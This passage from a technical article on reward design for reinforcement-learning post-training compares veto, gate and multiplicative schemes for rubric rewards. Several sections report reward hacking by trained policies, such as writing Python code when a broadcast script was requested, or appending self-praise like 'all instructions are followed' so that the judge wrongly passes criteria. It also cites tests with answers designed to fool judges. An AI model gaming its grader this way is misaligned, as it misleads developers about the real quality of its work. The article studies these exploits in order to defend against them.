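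Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, offer a closer comparison, because they applied vetoes only to criteria against exploits. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer written by GPT-4.1. If the policy's answer has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick. For example, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the checklist asked only whether the answer was a script. The policy wrote a program in Python, so the judge added a criterion requiring a broadcast script and not a programming script. The reward is

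r = (share of all criteria met) × s₁ × s₂ × …

where each s is the 1 or 0 verdict on one of the added anti-exploit criteria. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, starting from the version without instruction training.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench, all conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original checklist | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Anti-exploit criteria, averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
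| Anti-exploit criteria as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Vetoes, judge without a reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

Turning the added criteria into vetoes improved every score, by 1.0 to 2.1 points. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploits when the judge had a reference answer, but only 67.1% when it didn't. However, with the less reliable decisions (last row), the policy did worse on two of the three tests than with the original checklist. Li, Song and colleagues note that a veto also magnifies the effect of a badly specified criterion.

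Yu and colleagues' method raised average scores on 15 image tests by 0.8 to 1.7 points over training on the final answer alone. The method also gave credit for more than the final answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

### Removing a reward without paying for good behaviour

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used a veto that can only lower the reward. They trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev with rewards from a model of human preferences and from criteria on whether the image followed the request. In 205 failures of the trained generator, they repeatedly found garbled or unrequested lettering, and images that looked like photographs although the user had asked for another style.

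The researchers then added detectors for both faults. If z is an image's preference score, standardised so that the average is 0, and v is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the new preference score is

z′ = z − v × max(z, 0)

A fault cancels a positive score and leaves a negative one unchanged. The alternative is to add the detector's verdict to the total as one more criterion. The next table compares the two methods on invented images, with a pass on the detector worth 1 point.

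| Preference score | Added: clean | Added: faulty | Veto: clean | Veto: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 (striking) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| +0.2 (decent) | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| −1.0 (ugly) | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

When the verdict is added, a striking image with garbled lettering scores 1.5 and beats a decent clean one at 1.2. An ugly image also earns a full point for avoiding the fault, so the policy can raise its reward by satisfying the detector instead of making better images. With the veto, the decent clean image scores higher than the garbled one, and an ugly image gains nothing from being clean. Deducting a point for the fault instead of rewarding its absence would not help, because the two schemes differ only by a constant, which cancels in training. The veto instead removes only the preference reward that the fault may have helped to earn.

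Leaving negative scores unchanged also matters. If the rule multiplied every faulty image's score by zero, the ugly image's score would rise from −1.0 to 0, and the policy would gain by adding garbled lettering to it. The same could happen with a checklist that subtracts points. The HealthBench answer to the haemophilia patient scored −3 before clipping, so multiplying that score by zero because the answer failed to direct the user to emergency help would have raised it.

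Ban and colleagues trained an image generator using two preference models, then measured how often a Gemini model preferred its images to the untrained generator's.

| Use of the detectors | Arena preference model | PickScore preference model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Added to the reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The veto did far better than adding the verdicts, but no better than leaving the detectors out. The generator trained with the veto won more of its comparisons through faithfulness to the request (16%, against 9% for the one trained without detectors) and clean lettering (9% against 3%). Averaging the weights of these two networks raised the win rates to 66.0% and 62.6%. All of these results come from a single random seed.

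*V-Rubrics* applies a one-sided veto to written answers. An answer earns nothing for avoiding a listed fault, but if it commits one, it loses all credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria. An empty answer also scores zero, so a policy whose every attempt contains a fault gains nothing by leaving the answer empty. It would gain if each fault subtracted points. But dangerous advice also scores the same as a polite refusal, so the reward can't train the policy to prefer the refusal.

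### When the judge is wrong

Vetoes multiply the effect of a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly fails a good answer with probability e on each of m veto criteria, and the errors are independent, the share of good answers that score zero is

1 − (1 − e)ᵐ

| Wrong failures per criterion | 1 veto | 3 vetoes | 10 vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% |

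With ten criteria and a 5% error rate, grading errors lower a good answer's expected reward by 0.40 if every criterion is a veto, but by only 0.05 if the verdicts are averaged.

Errors may not be independent. If the judge made all its mistakes on the same answers, ten vetoes would cancel only 5% of the good ones. Yu and colleagues' figures suggest that assuming independence is roughly accurate. Their judge was right on 95.0% of criteria, and checklists averaged 3.15 criteria each. If its errors were independent, it would judge every criterion on a checklist correctly about 85% of the time, and it actually did so 87.3% of the time. These figures count wrong passes as well as wrong failures.

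Random failures slow training more than they misdirect it. If 60% of good answers score 1 and all bad answers score 0, good answers still have the higher average reward. The damage is worse when the judge regularly fails one kind of good answer. Suppose the judge rejects "dial 999" because the criterion mentions an ambulance. That wording would lose a twentieth of the reward in an average of twenty criteria, but it would lose all of it under a veto, so training would remove it.

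Asking the judge several times reduces random errors. If each verdict is wrong 5% of the time and a veto requires two failures out of three independent verdicts, the error rate per criterion falls to 0.7%. Ten veto criteria would then cancel 7% of good answers instead of 40%. Repetition does little when the judge makes the same mistake each time.

A wrong pass has the opposite effect, because it releases the whole reward. Suppose answer B adds "see a doctor if the pain persists", and the judge accepts this as telling the man to call an ambulance. In a plain average, the mistake adds 0.05 to B's reward. Under the veto, it raises the reward from 0 to 0.80, an increase sixteen times as large. A policy that often tells the man to call an ambulance might not learn this trick, since the judge would accept most of those answers and reject some that use the trick. But if no other answer in a group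 mentions the ambulance, an answer that the judge wrongly passes is the only one with any reward, and training strongly reinforces it.

He et al. trained a policy that learned to add statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which led the judge to pass criteria it should have failed. Besides training a better judge, the researchers added two criteria to every checklist. An answer must be free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and its last sentence must be complete. Because the reward was all-or-nothing, failing either criterion vetoed the whole answer. When the researchers removed these criteria, the self-praise and overlong answers tended to return.

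Yu and colleagues reduced wrong passes by limiting what the judge, a language model, could see. When a criterion has a definite target, such as a time or a number, the judge only extracts the value from the answer, without knowing the correct value. A program then compares them. To test this, the researchers made 1,000 faulty answers, some of them designed to fool the judge.

| Judging method | Right on ordinary answers | Wrong credit, no final answer given | Wrong credit, designed to fool the judge |
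|---|---|---|---|
| Target hidden, program compares | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Target visible to the model | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The three methods are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the difference. Even the best method gave undeserved credit to almost a fifth of the deliberately deceptive answers, a high rate for a criterion that controls the whole reward.

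### Groups in which every answer scores zero

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, and a veto can produce many such groups. If the veto gives zero to every answer that omits the ambulance, and only 2% of answers mention it, every reward is zero in about 72% of groups of sixteen. When only 0.1% mention it, the figure is about 98%. A plain average would still reward better headings and antacid advice in these groups. Learning nothing is preferable if rewarding those features makes the policy less likely to mention the ambulance, but most of the computation is wasted.

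When exactly one of the sixteen answers mentions the ambulance, its advantage is +3.9 however few minor criteria it meets, whereas with the plain average it could be negative. The veto leaves fewer groups to learn from, but the remaining groups favour the right answer. Once every answer mentions the ambulance, the veto has no effect, and the policy again trains on an average of the other criteria, with the same incentive to pad.

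An all-or-nothing reward worked for Llama 4 Maverick partly because the model already met every criterion in about half of the test conversations before training, so most groups probably contained both passes and failures. A model that rarely meets the whole checklist would earn almost no reward at first.

For this reason, Verma regards gating as a remedy for reward hacking but not for a model that cannot yet do the task. In Verma's search agent, the gate on the side rewards opens gradually. F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward is

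r = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The factor in front of the side rewards is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A nearly correct answer therefore gets some credit for using the retrieved text, whereas a gate that opened only at an F1 of 1 would give it none. Verma also argues that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable. That shouldn't matter for GRPO, which treats the reward as a plain number and never differentiates it, so the benefit must come from the partial credit.

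When penalties are also behind the gate, a completely wrong answer loses no points for repeated searches or malformed requests, while a correct one still incurs most of the penalty. If the penalties exceeded the grounding reward by more than about 1.37 points, a perfect answer would score below a completely wrong one. Whether this can happen depends on the weights, but a developer can avoid it by gating only the rewards or capping the penalties.

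The choice of training prompts also affects how often groups tie. Yu and colleagues kept only prompts where at least one of eight answers from the untrained model got no credit on an essential criterion. On one dataset, this cut the number of prompts from about 38,900 to 9,600 and the average starting score from 0.82 to 0.42. The filter removes prompts where none of the eight answers triggered the gate, but keeps those where all of them did. Huang and colleagues dropped both high-scoring and low-scoring prompts.

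### Scaling the reward instead of cancelling it

A gate multiplies the reward by 0 or 1, but a developer can also multiply it by a fraction. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, do this to shorten answers. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), uses

r = R × S, where S = 1 / (1 + αℓ/ℓ̄)

Here R is the task reward, ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ̄ is the group's average length, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When R is a pass/fail verdict on correctness, brevity counts only for correct answers, as in TAG and in GDPO's conditional length reward. The formula also works with a reward model whose scores can take any value, unlike a gate that opens only at R = 1.

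The researchers compare this with the additive form R + λS. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an answer's distance from its group's mean is

additive: (R − R̄) + λ(S − S̄)

multiplicative: R(S − S̄) + S̄(R − R̄) − cov(R, S)

where a bar marks the group's mean and the covariance is the same for every answer in the group. In the additive form, being shorter than average is worth the same amount to every answer, including a worthless one. In the multiplicative form, its value is proportional to R. With α = 0.5, an answer half as long as average has S = 0.80, and one that is 50% longer than average has S = 0.57. The shorter length is worth 0.18 points to an answer with R = 0.8, and 0.05 points to one with R = 0.2.

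Li, Lou and colleagues say the multiplicative form removes compensation, but this is strictly true only when R is 0. A short answer with R = 0.6 scores 0.48, while a long one with R = 0.8 scores 0.46, so brevity still makes up for a moderate loss of quality. This may be acceptable for length, but a developer would probably not want the same trade-off if R measured whether medical advice was safe.

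If the penalty is too strong, training can discourage correct answers. Suppose a group has four correct answers of 500 tokens, two correct ones of 1,500 and two wrong ones of 1,000. With α = 0.5, the long correct answers score 0.54, slightly above the group's mean of 0.52, so training reinforces them. With α = 1, they score 0.37 against a mean of 0.41, so training discourages them. GR³ therefore adjusts the penalty so that typical good answers keep a positive advantage.

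The table compares several reward designs after 800 steps of training on mathematics. The designs in the two middle rows penalise long answers only when they are correct, with the penalty's strength in brackets.

| Training reward | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Gated length penalty (0.01) | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
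| Gated length penalty (0.2) | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

GR³ shortened answers without losing accuracy. The gated penalties did no harm on AIME but lowered scores by 11 and 27 points on MATH500, an easier set of problems. The researchers attribute the drop to a bias towards shallow reasoning on easy problems. A side reward gated on correctness can therefore still do harm by changing how the model works on problems it already solves. GR³ differs from the gated penalties in more than the multiplication, so the comparison doesn't show how much the multiplication contributed.

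Another way to soften a veto is to cancel only part of the reward, as the blocks in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* do. This limits the damage when the grader wrongly fails an answer, but it again lets an answer make up for a failure by doing well on other criteria.

### Which criteria suit a veto

Existing importance labels can suggest which criteria to make vetoes. In their instructions for writing checklists, Gunjal and colleagues define an essential criterion as a critical fact or safety check whose omission "invalidates the response". Their own bicarbonate checklist shows that this label can be too broad, since it marks both applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq as essential. The table shows what happens to the four invented answers if one or both of these criteria become vetoes.

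| Answer | Weighted sum | Both essential criteria as vetoes | Only the dose as a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: formula and safe dose | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| B: formula, five times the safe dose | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| C: safe dose, no calculation | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| D: no dose | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

With both vetoes, C's safe recommendation scores the same as B's dangerous one. With only the dose as a veto, C's advantage rises from −0.03 to +0.34 and B's falls from −0.44 to −0.91. The right dose is useful even without the calculation, while a patient who gets the wrong dose benefits little from seeing the calculation. A developer can test any proposed veto by imagining an answer that fails only that criterion and asking whether it should score the same as the worst answer in the group.

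The criterion must also apply to the prompt. Photographic realism is a fault only when the user wants another style, so Ban and colleagues had a language model decide in advance which detectors applied to each request. With the Arena preference model, skipping this check lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 55.9%. With PickScore, skipping it made almost no difference under the Gemini judge but lowered the win rate by about 3 points under GPT-5.4, a second judge.

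Narrow faults that a program or a well-informed judge can recognise, such as repetition loops or Python code in place of a broadcast script, fit these conditions well. Broad demands such as "contains no errors" fit badly, because a long answer will nearly always fail them and the judge will often be wrong about which answers fail.

The ambulance criterion meets most of the conditions. It depends only on the user's symptoms, no other advice makes up for failing it, and a judge can check for a plain instruction to call an ambulance now. The obstacle is that only 2% of the model's answers pass it at the start. A developer could first train the model to imitate answers that mention the ambulance, then turn the criterion into a veto once most groups contain at least one such answer. If 20% of answers passed, about 97% of groups of sixteen would contain one.
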